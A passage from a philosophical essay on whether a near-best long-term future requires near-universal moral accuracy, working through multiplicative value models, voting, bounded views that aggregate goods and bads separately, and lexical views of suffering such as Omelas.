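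On this picture, the moral agreement we see today is weak evidence that people would agree later, because almost nobody has taken their moral reasoning very far. People also have practical reasons to agree for now. A hedonist and someone who thinks that wellbeing consists in getting what you want will both support better hospitals, since illness is bad for pleasure and frustrates people's plans. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the hedonist might move towards undifferentiated bliss, in which people have hardly any preferences left to satisfy. The underlying disagreement only has serious consequences when people have the means to act on it fully. Future people may also redesign their own minds, or take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities, and then they won't even reason in the same way.

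The comparison assumes flat ground. If there is only one hill and two walkers always head uphill, they will meet at the top however far apart they began. Moral realists can say that reflection works this way, because the truth gives everyone's reasoning a common direction. Forethought agrees that accurate beliefs are more likely to spread if realism is true, but expects the truth to be so strange that many people wouldn't be motivated by it. Antirealists who reflect in different ways have no such common direction. They can differ in how they weigh first intuitions against simplicity, and in how far they are willing to move from their starting views, without any of them making a mistake that the others could point out.

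Some errors might also persist because people decline to let reflection correct them. In Forethought's example, someone might buy her partner a birthday present even though she suspects that, after many years of ethical reflection, she would no longer think her partner's interests special enough to justify the expense. Similarly, politicians tend to pick advisers who share their outlook and can tell them how to put it into practice. Such an error loses as much value as one that no amount of reflection could correct.

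Whether an agent belongs to the accurate share depends on what she believes and wants when she commits her resources, and on whether she can change her mind afterwards, rather than on her present opinions alone. A utilitarian who fills a galaxy with a slightly mistaken kind of bliss may lose little if she is willing and able to replace it when she learns of the mistake, but learning of it won't help if nobody can undo what she has built.

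## Views on which value is a product of many factors

A person can be wrong about several moral questions, and a mistake about one may reduce the value of what she gets right about the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future could be the product of several more or less independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If so, one factor near zero brings the product near zero, even if the others are high.

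One of their examples is a civilisation of happy, free clones. If it scores 1 for happiness, 1 for autonomy and 0.05 for diversity, the average is 0.68 but the product is 0.05. A wide variety of happy drones, engineered for their tasks, would score low on autonomy instead. Even total utilitarianism involves a product, because total wellbeing is the number of lives multiplied by average wellbeing. A universe full of beings who feel almost nothing is therefore worth very little.

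The idea that value doesn't simply add up is much older. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, as does bare consciousness, but that somebody's awareness of a beautiful object is very valuable. The clones may form an organic unity on a much larger scale, since each life could be excellent and the fault appears only when we consider them together. But Moore gave no formula, and his principle doesn't imply multiplication, because a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts without becoming worthless when one part is missing.

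### The issues a society could get wrong

Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss four groups of issues on which a rich and peaceful society could make a disastrous mistake without noticing:

- **Population ethics.** On the total view, the ideal future may contain vast numbers of beings with fairly modest wellbeing, so a small population of very happy people would miss almost all the value. On critical-level views, or on "variable-value" views that combine total and average wellbeing, the opposite could be true.
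- **Digital beings.** Treating them as property could be one mistake, and giving them full voting rights could be another. They may soon outvote everyone else because their numbers grow faster, and that could be a catastrophe if distinctively human values matter.
- **Wellbeing.** A future full of blissful machines might be close to ideal for a hedonist but nearly worthless to someone who also values knowledge, friendship and achievement.
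- **Space.** An equal division of the galaxies among everyone alive, with little opportunity to trade, would give many of them to people who have no use for them.

They then list nine more, including bans on the most valuable goods (much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs) and the choice of a method of moral reflection. They expect the full list to be far longer, and think there is often no safe option that would be great on most reasonable views.

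A mistake on any of these issues could plausibly be very bad, but that doesn't show that the losses multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that factory farming may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries. This is subtraction, since the animals' suffering would be just as bad if people were poorer. They also suggest that someone whose life is going well in every respect except for chronic pain may have wellbeing closer to a typical person's than to that of someone who also has good health. This too could be subtraction. If wellbeing were a product, chronic pain would take less from a lonely person than from a popular one, because it would remove the same fraction of a smaller total, and that seems wrong.

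So the argument that value is a product of many factors has to rest on cases like the clones, where a missing factor seems to make the others count for less. Some of the issues on the list are probably like this. For example, if digital beings have no experiences, their apparent happiness and freedom may be worth nothing.

### The toy model

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that the value of the future is the product of N factors, each drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so a factor is as likely to be near 0.1 as near 0.9. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is 0.5^N, which shrinks quickly as N grows. A future can also have a high average across its factors and still be nearly worthless. MacAskill gives the example of six factors with the values 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.021.

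With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the 99.9th percentile, which is 0.48, as the best feasible future. A mostly-great future has to score at least 0.24, and about 1.6% of futures do. But their definition puts the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile, which is 0.64 in this model. A mostly-great future would then have to score at least 0.32, and about 0.6% of futures do. The difference matters a little because the 1% threshold for a fussy view lies between the two percentages.

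A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a discussion of the essay, wondered whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures. In this model something does, because a flawless future scores 1, more than one and a half times the value of the best feasible future. The examples that follow treat a flawless future as the best feasible one, so if even the best feasible future contains some mistakes, they overstate how accurate people must be.

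The number of factors makes a large difference. With two factors instead of five, about 16% of futures are mostly great. The distribution of each factor matters even more. If each of the five factors is instead drawn uniformly from between 0.8 and 1, because societies tend to do fairly well on each issue, roughly 95% of futures are mostly great. So a view on which value is a product is fussy only if societies often do badly on at least one factor when nobody is trying hard to get it right. The long list of possible mistakes gives some reason to believe that, but the toy model assumes it.

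The model also gives the whole civilisation one score for each factor, so it doesn't show how many people have to be right, which depends on what is being multiplied.

### Many questions in every region

Suppose first that each agent runs her own region of the universe and has to answer K moral questions there. Let *a* now stand for the probability that she answers any one of them correctly, and assume that her answers are independent. One wrong answer makes her region worthless, and the values of the regions add up. If there are many agents with equal resources, the accurate share is then

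aᴷ

and this is also the value of the future, since flawed regions contribute nothing.

| Number of questions (K) | Accurate share if a = 90% | Accuracy per question for a mostly-great future | Accuracy per question for a near-best future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 87.1% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 93.3% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 12% | 96.6% | 99.5% |

With ten questions, people who are right nine times out of ten lose nearly two-thirds of the value. With one question for each of the thirteen groups or items that Moorhouse and MacAskill name, the loss rises to three-quarters.

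Even when value is a product of many factors, the share that must be accurate is still only half for a mostly-great future and nine-tenths for a near-best one. Multiplying the factors makes it harder for an agent to count as accurate, because she has to be right about all of them, but her neighbour's mistakes don't reduce the value of her own region.

Another commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* objected that if value is this fragile, improving one factor hardly helps, because people will still get many of the others wrong. MacAskill replied that this would be true with a hundred factors but perhaps not with five. If agents had a 90% chance of getting each of a hundred questions right, only about one agent in 38,000 would get them all right, and correcting one widespread mistake would barely change that. So it matters a great deal whether the list of issues contains a handful of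 separate questions or hundreds.

### Products of averages

The clones suggest a different structure, because diversity belongs to a civilisation as a whole. No single clone lacks it. A view might therefore give the civilisation an average score on each factor, weighted by resources, and multiply the averages:

V = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

Suppose there are ten factors, a tenth of all resources belongs to people who are wrong about all of them, and everyone else is completely right. If the value of the future is the sum of the values of its regions, the future loses a tenth of its value. If it is instead the product of each factor's average across regions, the same people lower all ten averages to 0.9, and the value of the future falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

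If value is the product of K factors, accurate agents hold a share p, and everyone else scores zero on every factor, the future is worth pᴷ times as much as the best one. With ten factors, accurate agents must hold a 93% share for a mostly-great future, which has only half the value of the best, and a 99% share for a near-best one. In this case, the theory of value itself requires near-unanimity even for a mostly-great future.

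The view that a world's value is the product of its average scores on many factors is hard to accept if most of those factors describe individual lives. In a world where half the people are happy slaves and the other half are free but miserable, the average scores for happiness and freedom are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25. But nobody in this world is both happy and free, so if happiness and freedom are valuable only together, the world should be worth nothing. It is also unclear why freeing the slaves should make lives better in a distant galaxy where everyone was already free.

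Averages make more sense for factors like diversity and equality, which involve comparing people with one another. There may be only a few such factors. If there are two, the required shares are 71% for a mostly-great future and 95% for a near-best one.

In the same discussion, one participant proposed a view of this kind, which multiplies people's average wellbeing by a function of population size that grows more and more slowly. MacAskill answered that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed a version of this. On such a view, if a tenth of people have lives worth nothing and the population stays the same size, the average falls by a tenth, and so does the value of the future. The loss doesn't compound because only one factor falls.

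### When everyone has to succeed

Near-unanimity would also be necessary if the factors were the agents themselves, so that one person's failure ruined the future for everyone. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) models production processes like this. Its title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. In the model, a firm's output is proportional to its workers' skills multiplied together. A worker's skill, q, is the average fraction of the product's maximum value that remains after she does her task. A restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones, because each task needs someone who does it well.

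The same reasoning applies to moral accuracy. If n agents each make a ruinous mistake with probability ε, independently of one another, the probability that nobody does is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For that probability to be at least a half, ε can be at most about 0.69/n. A thousand agents could each have an error rate of about one in 1,400. The hundred billion citizens of common-sense utopia would need an error rate below one in 144 billion, or below about one in 950 billion for a 90% chance that nobody makes a ruinous mistake. An agent's wealth would no longer matter either, because a poor person's mistake would be as ruinous as a rich person's.

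But Kremer describes an economy with many firms. A careless worker ruins her own firm's product but not those of other firms, so skills multiply within each firm and output adds up across firms. The same could be true of a civilisation in which ten people jointly run each galaxy and one person's mistake ruins only that galaxy. If a tenth of the population is mistaken and people are assigned to galaxies at random, 35% of galaxies succeed. If the mistaken people all live in the same galaxies, 90% succeed.

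Kremer shows that competition causes this kind of sorting among firms, because a skilled worker adds more value alongside other skilled workers. For example, if two workers have a skill of 0.9, two have a skill of 0.5, and two firms need two workers each, mixed pairs produce 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90, while matched pairs produce 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. People with similar moral views may also choose to settle together. But a galaxy full of confident, contented people may show no sign that they are wrong, whereas a firm can observe which of its products fail.

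The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied a less severe version of the same problem. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared different ways in which individual efforts can combine into a public good. Efforts might simply add up. Under a best-shot rule, only the greatest effort counts, as when one boat plants a flag on an island. Under a weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts:

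X = min xᵢ

where xᵢ is what person i contributes. If each household maintains a stretch of a sea wall, the lowest stretch determines how well the wall protects the town, and every household has a veto over everyone's safety. However, small shortfalls don't compound. If all the stretches are 90% as high as they should be, the wall is 90% as high as it should be. If a thousand households' efforts were multiplied, the same shortfalls would leave practically nothing.

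The weakest-link rule most closely resembles maximin, which judges an outcome by how well off its worst-off member is. People associate maximin with John Rawls, although he applied a principle of this kind to a society's basic institutions and the social positions within it, and didn't offer it as a ranking of all possible futures. Kremer's formula most closely resembles the Nash social welfare function, which multiplies people's levels of wellbeing, so the result is zero if any one person's wellbeing is zero. Economists use it to compare ways of dividing goods among a fixed group.

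Both rules combine lives, however, and neither takes account of people's moral opinions. A billion people could have false theories of value without making the worst-off person worse off. To conclude that everyone must be morally right, we would also have to assume that each mistaken person ruins at least one life and that nobody can prevent it. That may be true of some mistakes. Suppose an ascetic wrongly believes that comfort and friendship are worthless, and gives up both until her own life has no value. On the Nash rule, a future that contains her has no value, even if it also contains a galaxy of flourishing people. It is much more natural to conclude that the rule is a poor guide to the value of large futures than that the value of everyone else's happiness depends on her being right.

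The rule looks less extreme if we take the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n people's wellbeing. If one person in a hundred billion falls from full wellbeing to half, the product halves, but the geometric mean hardly changes. Small failures by a few people can therefore matter little under a multiplicative rule, though a single life worth exactly zero still brings the geometric mean to zero. The choice between the product and its root needs its own justification.

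### Who makes which mistakes

In the ten-question example, people who control 90% of resources have the right answer to any given question. This doesn't determine the value of the future, which also depends on whether the same people are wrong each time.

| Who makes the mistakes | Value if each region stands alone | Value if averages are multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth on each question, independently | 35% | 35% |
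| The same tenth on all ten questions | 90% | 35% |
| Everyone on exactly one question, a tenth on each | 0% | 35% |

If each region stands alone, it is best for the mistakes to be concentrated in as few people as possible. In the last row of the table, everyone is right about nine questions out of ten, but the accurate share is zero. A poll that asked about each issue separately would give the same results in all three cases.

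There is some reason to expect real mistakes to cluster. Someone who thinks only biological beings matter may therefore be wrong about digital rights, population size and the use of space. Someone who reflects carefully is likely to avoid many mistakes at once. But different temperaments may also produce different blind spots. A hedonist may be right about digital minds but wrong about friendship, and a traditionalist the reverse.

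Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that making the factors more correlated could greatly increase the expected value of the future, even if no individual factor improved on average. In the toy model, the average product of five independent uniform factors is 1/32, or about 0.03. If all five always have the same value, it is 1/6, or about 0.17. The proportion of futures that are mostly great rises from 0.6% to about 13%, even though the best feasible future also becomes better. A society might therefore gain a lot by improving something that affects all its decisions, such as the quality of its public reasoning. The disadvantage of correlation is that a society that does badly on one factor tends to do badly on the others too.

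### Questions settled by a vote

A society may decide some questions once for everyone, rather than separately in each region, such as whether people can own digital beings or how to divide the galaxies. A bare majority of accurate votes on each question is then enough, as with a vote on a single plan for all the galaxies, but different voters can make up that majority on each question.

In the earlier example, everyone is wrong about exactly one of the ten questions, and a tenth of the population is wrong about each. On each question, the 90% who are right outvote the 10% who are wrong, so the society gets all ten answers right and loses no value, even though no one in it is right about everything.

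The way they vote matters, though. If they vote on complete plans for the future instead of one question at a time, and everyone proposes the plan she believes in, ten plans will each get a tenth of the votes, and all ten will contain a mistake.

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows why a majority can be much more reliable than the individual voters. If voters choose between two answers, and each is independently more likely than not to pick the correct one, the probability that the majority is correct approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and has about an 81% chance of getting ten separate questions all right. If each voter instead decided all ten questions alone for their own region, only about 0.6% of the regions would be free of mistakes.

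The theorem assumes that voters err independently. If all 101 voters follow the same adviser, who is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time, and the chance of ten correct decisions falls back to 0.6%. Shared sources of error are common in ethics, where people inherit views from the same culture. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that future decision-makers may rely on AI advisers whose training has biased them towards convenient conclusions. If voters tend to be wrong, a larger electorate makes the majority less likely to be right. With 101 independent voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

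Condorcet's result also requires people to vote on their judgements of what is right. MacAskill notes that voting systems differ in whether they combine people's judgements or their preferences, and in whether they encourage people to express considered moral views or narrow self-interest. If a majority votes to allow the ownership of digital beings because its members would gain from it, the size of the majority is no evidence that ownership is acceptable. An antirealist also needs a reason to think other people are more likely than not to vote for the answer she would reach on ideal reflection.

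A civilisation will probably settle some questions collectively and leave others to individuals. If it gets four of the ten questions right by voting, and people who are 90% accurate on each question answer the other six for their own regions, then 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the regions make no mistakes. That is just enough for a mostly-great future. If a single ruler with the same accuracy decided all ten, there would be a 35% chance of getting everything right and a 65% chance of losing all the value.

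### Mistakes that cost only part of the value

These calculations treat a single mistake as ruinous, which is often too pessimistic, because one good thing can partly make up for the lack of another. A factory with an unreliable power supply can buy a generator, and deeper friendships may partly compensate people for having little variety in their lives.

Economists also allow for such partial losses. Kremer mentions that garments with slight imperfections sell for half price, and his measure of skill covers both a worker who always takes 5% off a product's value and one who destroys it 5% of the time. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on why incomes per person in the richest countries are more than fifty times those in the poorest, likewise treats a problem anywhere in a production chain as reducing output.

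Suppose each moral mistake halves the value of a region. An agent who answers correctly with probability *a* then keeps, on average, a fraction (1 + a)/2 of the value on each question. With ten independent questions and 90% accuracy, the future is worth 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so it is mostly great. It would be worth 35% if a single mistake destroyed all the value. The accuracy required for a mostly-great future falls from 93.3% to 86.6%, and for a near-best future from 99.0% to 97.9%.

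If a mistake halves a region's value instead of destroying it, the future gains most when mistakes are spread most evenly. When everyone is wrong about exactly one question, every region keeps half its value, and the future goes from worthless to the threshold of mostly great. When the same tenth of people are wrong about all ten questions, the change hardly matters, because ten halvings leave their regions with less than a thousandth of their value.

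If each mistake reduces a region's value by only a tenth, 90% accuracy on each of ten questions gives the future 0.99¹⁰, or just over 90%, of the best achievable value. The future is then near-best even though only about a third of the agents are right about everything. But a view with such small penalties hardly treats one flaw as enough to spoil a future.

Some mistakes probably reduce value more than others. If experience is what makes a life valuable, it is hard to think of anything that could compensate for a universe full of machines that feel nothing. A somewhat unequal distribution of galaxies seems much easier to make up for. If two of the ten questions are all-or-nothing and a mistake on any of the other eight halves a region's value, people who are right about each question 90% of the time reach 54% of the best possible value. To reach 90% of that value, they would need to be right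 about each question more than 98% of the time.

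## Views on which a trace of bad outweighs the good

On a linear view, a guarantee of common-sense utopia is worth far less than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise, because the utopia stays near one star. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat verdicts like this as a reason to think that value is bounded, meaning that it can't exceed some fixed amount however many resources a civilisation uses. If the bound applies to the difference humanity makes and is fairly low, a civilisation could get close to it using the resources of a few stars. Whether near-best futures are then easy to reach depends on how the view handles bads, such as lives full of suffering.

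Under *separate aggregation*, one adds up all the goods, weighted by how good they are, and applies a function that levels off at the bound. One does the same for the bads, and then subtracts the result for the bads from the result for the goods. With g units of goods, b units of bads and a function f,

V = f(g) − f(b)

Joint aggregation, by contrast, subtracts first and gives f(g − b).

To show how far separate and joint aggregation can diverge, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare an outcome with 10 units of goods and 1 unit of bads to one with 5 units of goods and no bads. They don't specify a function, but f(x) = x/(1 + x), which rises towards 1 without reaching it, illustrates the difference. Under separate aggregation, the mixed outcome is worth f(10) − f(1) = 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, and the pure one is worth f(5) = 0.83. Under joint aggregation, the mixed outcome is better, because it is worth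 f(9) = 0.90 and the pure one is still worth 0.83. Separate aggregation makes it worth giving up half the goods to avoid the one unit of bads, because the tenth unit of goods adds less than 0.01 while the first unit of bads takes away 0.5.

### One star in 10²²

Now let x count star systems, with one unit of goods equal to everything good in common-sense utopia and one unit of bads equally bad. Since f(1) = 1/2, common-sense utopia is just barely mostly great. Suppose a civilisation settles all of the roughly 10²² stars that MacAskill assumes are within reach, and uses every one of them well except for one, which it fills with bads. The goods are practically at their bound, so

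V ≈ 1 − f(b) = 1 / (1 + b)

With b = 1, the value is one half, so a mostly-great future can contain at most one star system of bads. A near-best future can contain at most a ninth of one, because 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9.

MacAskill compares one part in 10²² to a world with $400 trillion of wealth spending less than a ten-millionth of a cent on bad things. The correct figure is about four millionths of a cent, which is still tiny.

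If goods and bads count alike, and one star system of goods gets halfway to the bound, then one star system of bads takes away half the achievable value, whatever the particular function. The shape of the curve affects only how much bad a near-best future can contain. With 1 − 2⁻ˣ, for instance, the limit is 0.15 of a star system instead of 0.11. But the closer a small utopia gets to the bound, the less bad a future can contain without losing much of its value. If common-sense utopia gets 90% of the way, a ninth of a star system of bads is enough to halve the value of the future, and a near-best future can contain only an eighty-first. Raising the bound until a whole galaxy of bads was tolerable would make common-sense utopia worth almost nothing, and the view would start to resemble a linear one.

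One star system of bads is a trace only as a proportion of the reachable universe. Common-sense utopia has a hundred billion inhabitants at any time, so one star system of bads amounts to a hundred billion lives as bad as theirs are good, about twelve times the number of people alive today. Being appalled by that much misery is understandable, but it is harder to believe that it cancels half the value of everything else in the reachable universe.

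### Abstaining from bads without agreeing about goods

Suppose ten billion people own 10¹² stars each. If one of them uses a single star, a trillionth of her estate, for bad ends, she uses up the whole allowance for a mostly-great future, even if everyone uses every other star perfectly. If one owner in a million does the same, 10,000 star systems go to bads and the value of the future falls to about 0.0001. If the owners shared the allowance equally, each would get a ten-billionth of a star system, or about ten miserable lives on an estate with room for 10²³ people.

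These views require very little good by comparison. Nine well-used stars achieve 90% of the possible good, and ten achieve 91%. One owner could supply all ten from a hundred-billionth of her estate, and nobody else would have to know or care what is best. Nobody at all may have to know, since a civilisation can make up for inefficiency with scale. If every owner used her stars a trillionth as well as possible, together they would still produce as much good as ten billion well-used stars. Ada and Ben, the utilitarians who wanted different kinds of bliss, would have no reason to fight over galaxies, because ten stars would nearly satisfy each of them, as long as neither thought the other's bliss was bad.

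On these views, nearly everyone has to avoid producing bads, but hardly anyone has to be right about which goods are best. People can avoid producing bads without having true moral beliefs. An owner who never visits her estate does no harm, though on a linear view she wastes all of it. People may also avoid cruelty because it disgusts them or because their religion forbids it. The dangerous owners include the malicious and anyone who produces bads without recognising them, such as a man who runs a star system on the labour of digital minds and believes that they feel nothing.

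### Would the best future be free of bads?

A natural objection is that a civilisation spread across 10²² stars could not keep its bads down to one star system. If so, even the best feasible future contains some bads, so the standard for a mostly-great future is lower than it seemed.

But allowing for bads in the best feasible future doesn't lower the bar much. If the best feasible future contains one star system of bads, it gets half of the way to the bound, so a mostly-great future has to get a quarter of the way. Solving 1/(1 + b) = 1/4 gives b = 3, so a mostly-great future can contain three star systems of bads instead of one. A near-best future can contain about 1.2 instead of 0.11. In general, if the best feasible future contains b₀ star systems of bads, a mostly-great one can contain 2b₀ + 1. A civilisation could therefore put 2% of its resources to bad ends and still be mostly great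 only if the best feasible future put about 1% to bad ends.

The standard probably wouldn't fall, because a civilisation that couldn't get its share of bads below 1% would do better to stay small. With ten stars, it would have 9.9 star systems of goods and 0.1 of bads, for a value of 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82. If it settled the whole universe in the same proportions, it would have 10²⁰ star systems of bads, and the value would be about 10⁻²⁰. Unless such small futures are extraordinarily unlikely, the future at the 99.99th percentile would be either small or nearly free of bads, so the standard would stay high.

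A civilization that stays small also needs less accuracy. With ten stars, people can put one part in a hundred of their resources to bad ends and still have a mostly-great future, but with 10²² stars the limit is one part in 10²².

### Enforcement in place of belief

If people only need to abstain from producing bads, a law might be enough without shared moral belief. Common-sense utopia already has a similar rule, since its citizens may do almost anything as long as they don't harm others. If a government policed every star and prevented anyone from producing bads, only the people who write and enforce the law would have to be morally right, even if others were mistaken or malicious.

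Enforcers would have to be very thorough. If one owner in a million would otherwise misuse one star, the enforcers must stop 9,999 of every 10,000 cases to leave a mostly-great future. If the same owners would misuse their whole estates, the enforcers can miss only one in 10¹⁶ of those stars. Some of these owners may produce bads deliberately, to carry out threats, and would try hard not to be caught.

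The enforcers would also have to know what counts as bad. They could start with widely agreed cases such as torture, which is bad for the victim whether wellbeing consists in pleasure, satisfied preferences or a list of objective goods. But agreement on the clear cases isn't enough when the allowance is so small. If the law permits a practice that devotes a billionth of each star system to bads, the total across the universe is equivalent to 10¹³ star systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of decision-makers who might let some suffering persist out of respect for autonomy, when suffering should have counted for far more.

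People disagree about such cases even for familiar creatures. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) describes a dispute over chickens raised for meat in the United States. Norwood and Lusk reviewed the birds' conditions and judged that these farms don't cause large-scale suffering, which many of Mogensen's acquaintances find very hard to believe. Wild animals may be a worse problem. A cod can produce a million young or more, nearly all of which die before they can reproduce, and Mogensen thinks their brief lives may well fall short of being worth living, though perhaps only slightly. Common-sense utopia restores Earth as a natural paradise, so an enforcer who protected it might be protecting an enormous number of bad lives.

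However, permitting something bad could ruin the future, while banning something good would lose almost no value so long as ten good star systems remain. The enforcers could therefore ban everything doubtful without settling whether it was bad. They would need to recognise a few things that are certainly fine, which is much easier than working out exactly which things are bad.

Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a society could become so overbearing and paranoid about moral error that its vigilance does great harm. If people under constant surveillance only miss out on some of the benefits of freedom, the loss is tolerable on a bounded view. But if living in fear of the authorities is itself bad, even slightly, that badness adds up across every inhabited star system. The safest policy might then be to leave nearly all of the universe empty and supervise a handful of systems, where it would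 be acceptable for the enforcers to be wrong about one case in a hundred.

Enforcing a prohibition also assumes that those in power are right about bads. MacAskill sets aside futures in which people with the correct moral view impose it by force, because he sees no reason to expect them to win. A prohibition can mean that only the members of one government have to be right, instead of ten billion people, but if they are wrong, their mistake becomes law in every star system.

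### When there is no limit to how bad things can get

Applying f to the bads as well limits how bad a future full of misery can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is "totally wrong", and a calculation suggests why. A world with 999 star systems of bads and no goods has a value of −0.999, so no amount of further suffering can lower it by more than 0.001. Adding one five-hundredth of a star system of goods would raise it by about 0.002. On this view, it would therefore be better to fill the rest of the universe with suffering if that were necessary to add that tiny amount of good.

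They conclude that the least implausible bounded views aggregate separately and put no meaningful limit on how bad the bads can be. In the simplest version, every star system of bads takes away the same amount, w:

V = f(g) − w × b

The table assumes that goods are almost at their bound. Its last column shows what happens if one of the ten billion owners uses her whole estate for bad ends.

| How bads count | Star systems of bads in a mostly-great future | In a near-best future | Value if one owner's estate is all bad |
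|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, like goods | 1 | 0.11 | just above 0 |
| Unbounded, w = 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −10¹² |
| Unbounded, w = 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −10¹³ |

Removing the limit on bads hardly changes the allowance, but it makes exceeding it far worse. A single cruel owner leaves the future roughly as good as extinction if bads are bounded, but a trillion times as bad as the best future is good if they are unbounded. With w = 1, extinction is then the better prospect if the chance that somebody will do this is more than one in a trillion, even if everything would otherwise go perfectly. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise this worry about joint aggregation, but it is more serious here because extra goods can't make up for the bads.

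The main objection to limiting the value of goods but not the badness of bads comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, by Beard and Kaczmarek, recounts his example of two futures with the same number of people. In both, nearly everyone has an excellent life, but one person in ten billion has a life not worth living. In one future everyone lives in a single century, and in the other they are spread over ten billion centuries. If the value of good lives has a limit within each period and the badness of bad lives does not, the crowded future is very bad and the spread-out one is very good. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion.

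Beard and Kaczmarek add a version that doesn't depend on time. Adding more groups exactly like a very good population could make that population worse and eventually very bad. This happened to the civilisation that did well on ten stars but ruined its future by expanding with the same proportions.

Parfit thought that the badness of a wretched life should never diminish because there are many others like it, so he gave up the limit on goods. On what he called the Simple View, every life worth living is good in itself, and the combined goodness of such lives has no upper limit. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, still found views with a limit "less implausible" than some rivals, though open to strong objections. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that giving up the limit makes it harder to deny that some vast number of lives barely worth living is better than many excellent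 ones. Anyone who accepts the Simple View and just adds up wellbeing returns to a linear view, which requires much wider agreement about goods but doesn't require nearly everyone to abstain from bads.

### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

*Lexical* views go further, holding that some suffering is so severe that no amount of happiness in other lives outweighs it. The essay *Against Negative Utilitarianism* rejects these views and names Simon Knutsson and Brian Tomasik as defenders. Mogensen doesn't endorse the lexical view either, but he shows that it follows from assumptions many people would accept.

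A "lousy" life is one that is only just not worth living. Mogensen's two main assumptions are that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives, and that enough lousy lives outweigh any population of good ones. He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are transitive, and that people unaffected by a change make no difference to whether it is an improvement.

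Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a thousand lousy lives. By replacing tortured lives one at a time, we could conclude that ten billion tortured lives are no worse than ten trillion lousy ones, which contradicts the first assumption. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a thousand, so a single tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives. Since enough lousy lives outweigh any population of good lives, a single tortured life must also outweigh any population of good lives.

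One could avoid this conclusion by accepting that enough lousy lives are worse than ten billion lives of torture, as a total utilitarian does, or by holding that some lives are so good that they justify any number of lousy ones. Denying that we can rank every pair of populations helps less. Mogensen shows that a weaker conclusion still follows, namely that some fixed number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any number of good ones.

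On the lexical view, a future with one tortured life is worse than extinction, however good the rest of it is. Everyone would have to abstain from causing such suffering, and even that might not be enough, since accidents and disease can also make a life unbearable. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people, so each person's risk of such a life must be under one in 10²⁸ to keep the expected number below one. If up to ten billion such lives were acceptable, the risk could be as high as one in 10¹⁸. Moral agreement alone, however widespread, would not make a civilisation that safe.

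Critics therefore object that such views make extinction desirable. R. N. Smart raised this problem in 1958 for Karl Popper's claim that pleasure can't outweigh pain, and Roger Crisp has argued more recently that extinction might not be so bad. Mogensen gives two replies on behalf of the lexical view. First, its defenders could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. Second, a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine what anyone should do, so there may be other strong reasons to preserve humanity. The first reply makes the view less demanding but also irrelevant to most of the suffering that leads people to accept it. Michael Huemer separately objects that lexical views have absurd implications when risk is involved.

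Philosophers also disagree about whether happiness and suffering have a common scale. Johan Gustafsson, who defends classical utilitarianism, argues that if tiny pleasures match a set of pinpricks in intensity, enough of the pleasures should outweigh the pinpricks, and that anyone who doubts this is imagining pleasures that are too weak. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* objects that this assumes what he has to prove, because a negative utilitarian could define matching intensity so that the pleasures never outweigh the pains.

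### Omelas

Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) seems to support the lexical view. Omelas is a joyful city, and 1000-Word Philosophy's *Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones who Walk Away from Omelas"* (2022) notes that Le Guin invites readers who can imagine a better city to picture that one instead. But the city's happiness depends on the misery of one child, whom the citizens keep locked up in filth. If anyone rescued the child, all the prosperity and beauty of Omelas would vanish. Most citizens learn to live with this, but a few leave and never return.

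Many readers feel that no improvement to Omelas would make the bargain acceptable. This could be because what the citizens do to the child is unjustifiable, or because the child's suffering cancels the value of the city. Mogensen argues that the first explanation is more plausible. We admire those who leave for refusing to be complicit, though it is hard to see what good they achieve, since the child still suffers. Someone can think it absolutely wrong to use a child this way and still think that a world containing Omelas is far better than an empty one.

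Mogensen changes the story to separate the two judgements. The child now lives in a distant country, and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her, except that rescuing her would destroy it. He no longer feels that the city's beauty and delight are too little to justify letting her suffering continue. Jamie Mayerfeld, discussing a similar case from William James, says that such a change doesn't alter his own intuition. Only Mayerfeld's reaction supports the claim that one victim's suffering can outweigh the happiness of a paradise.

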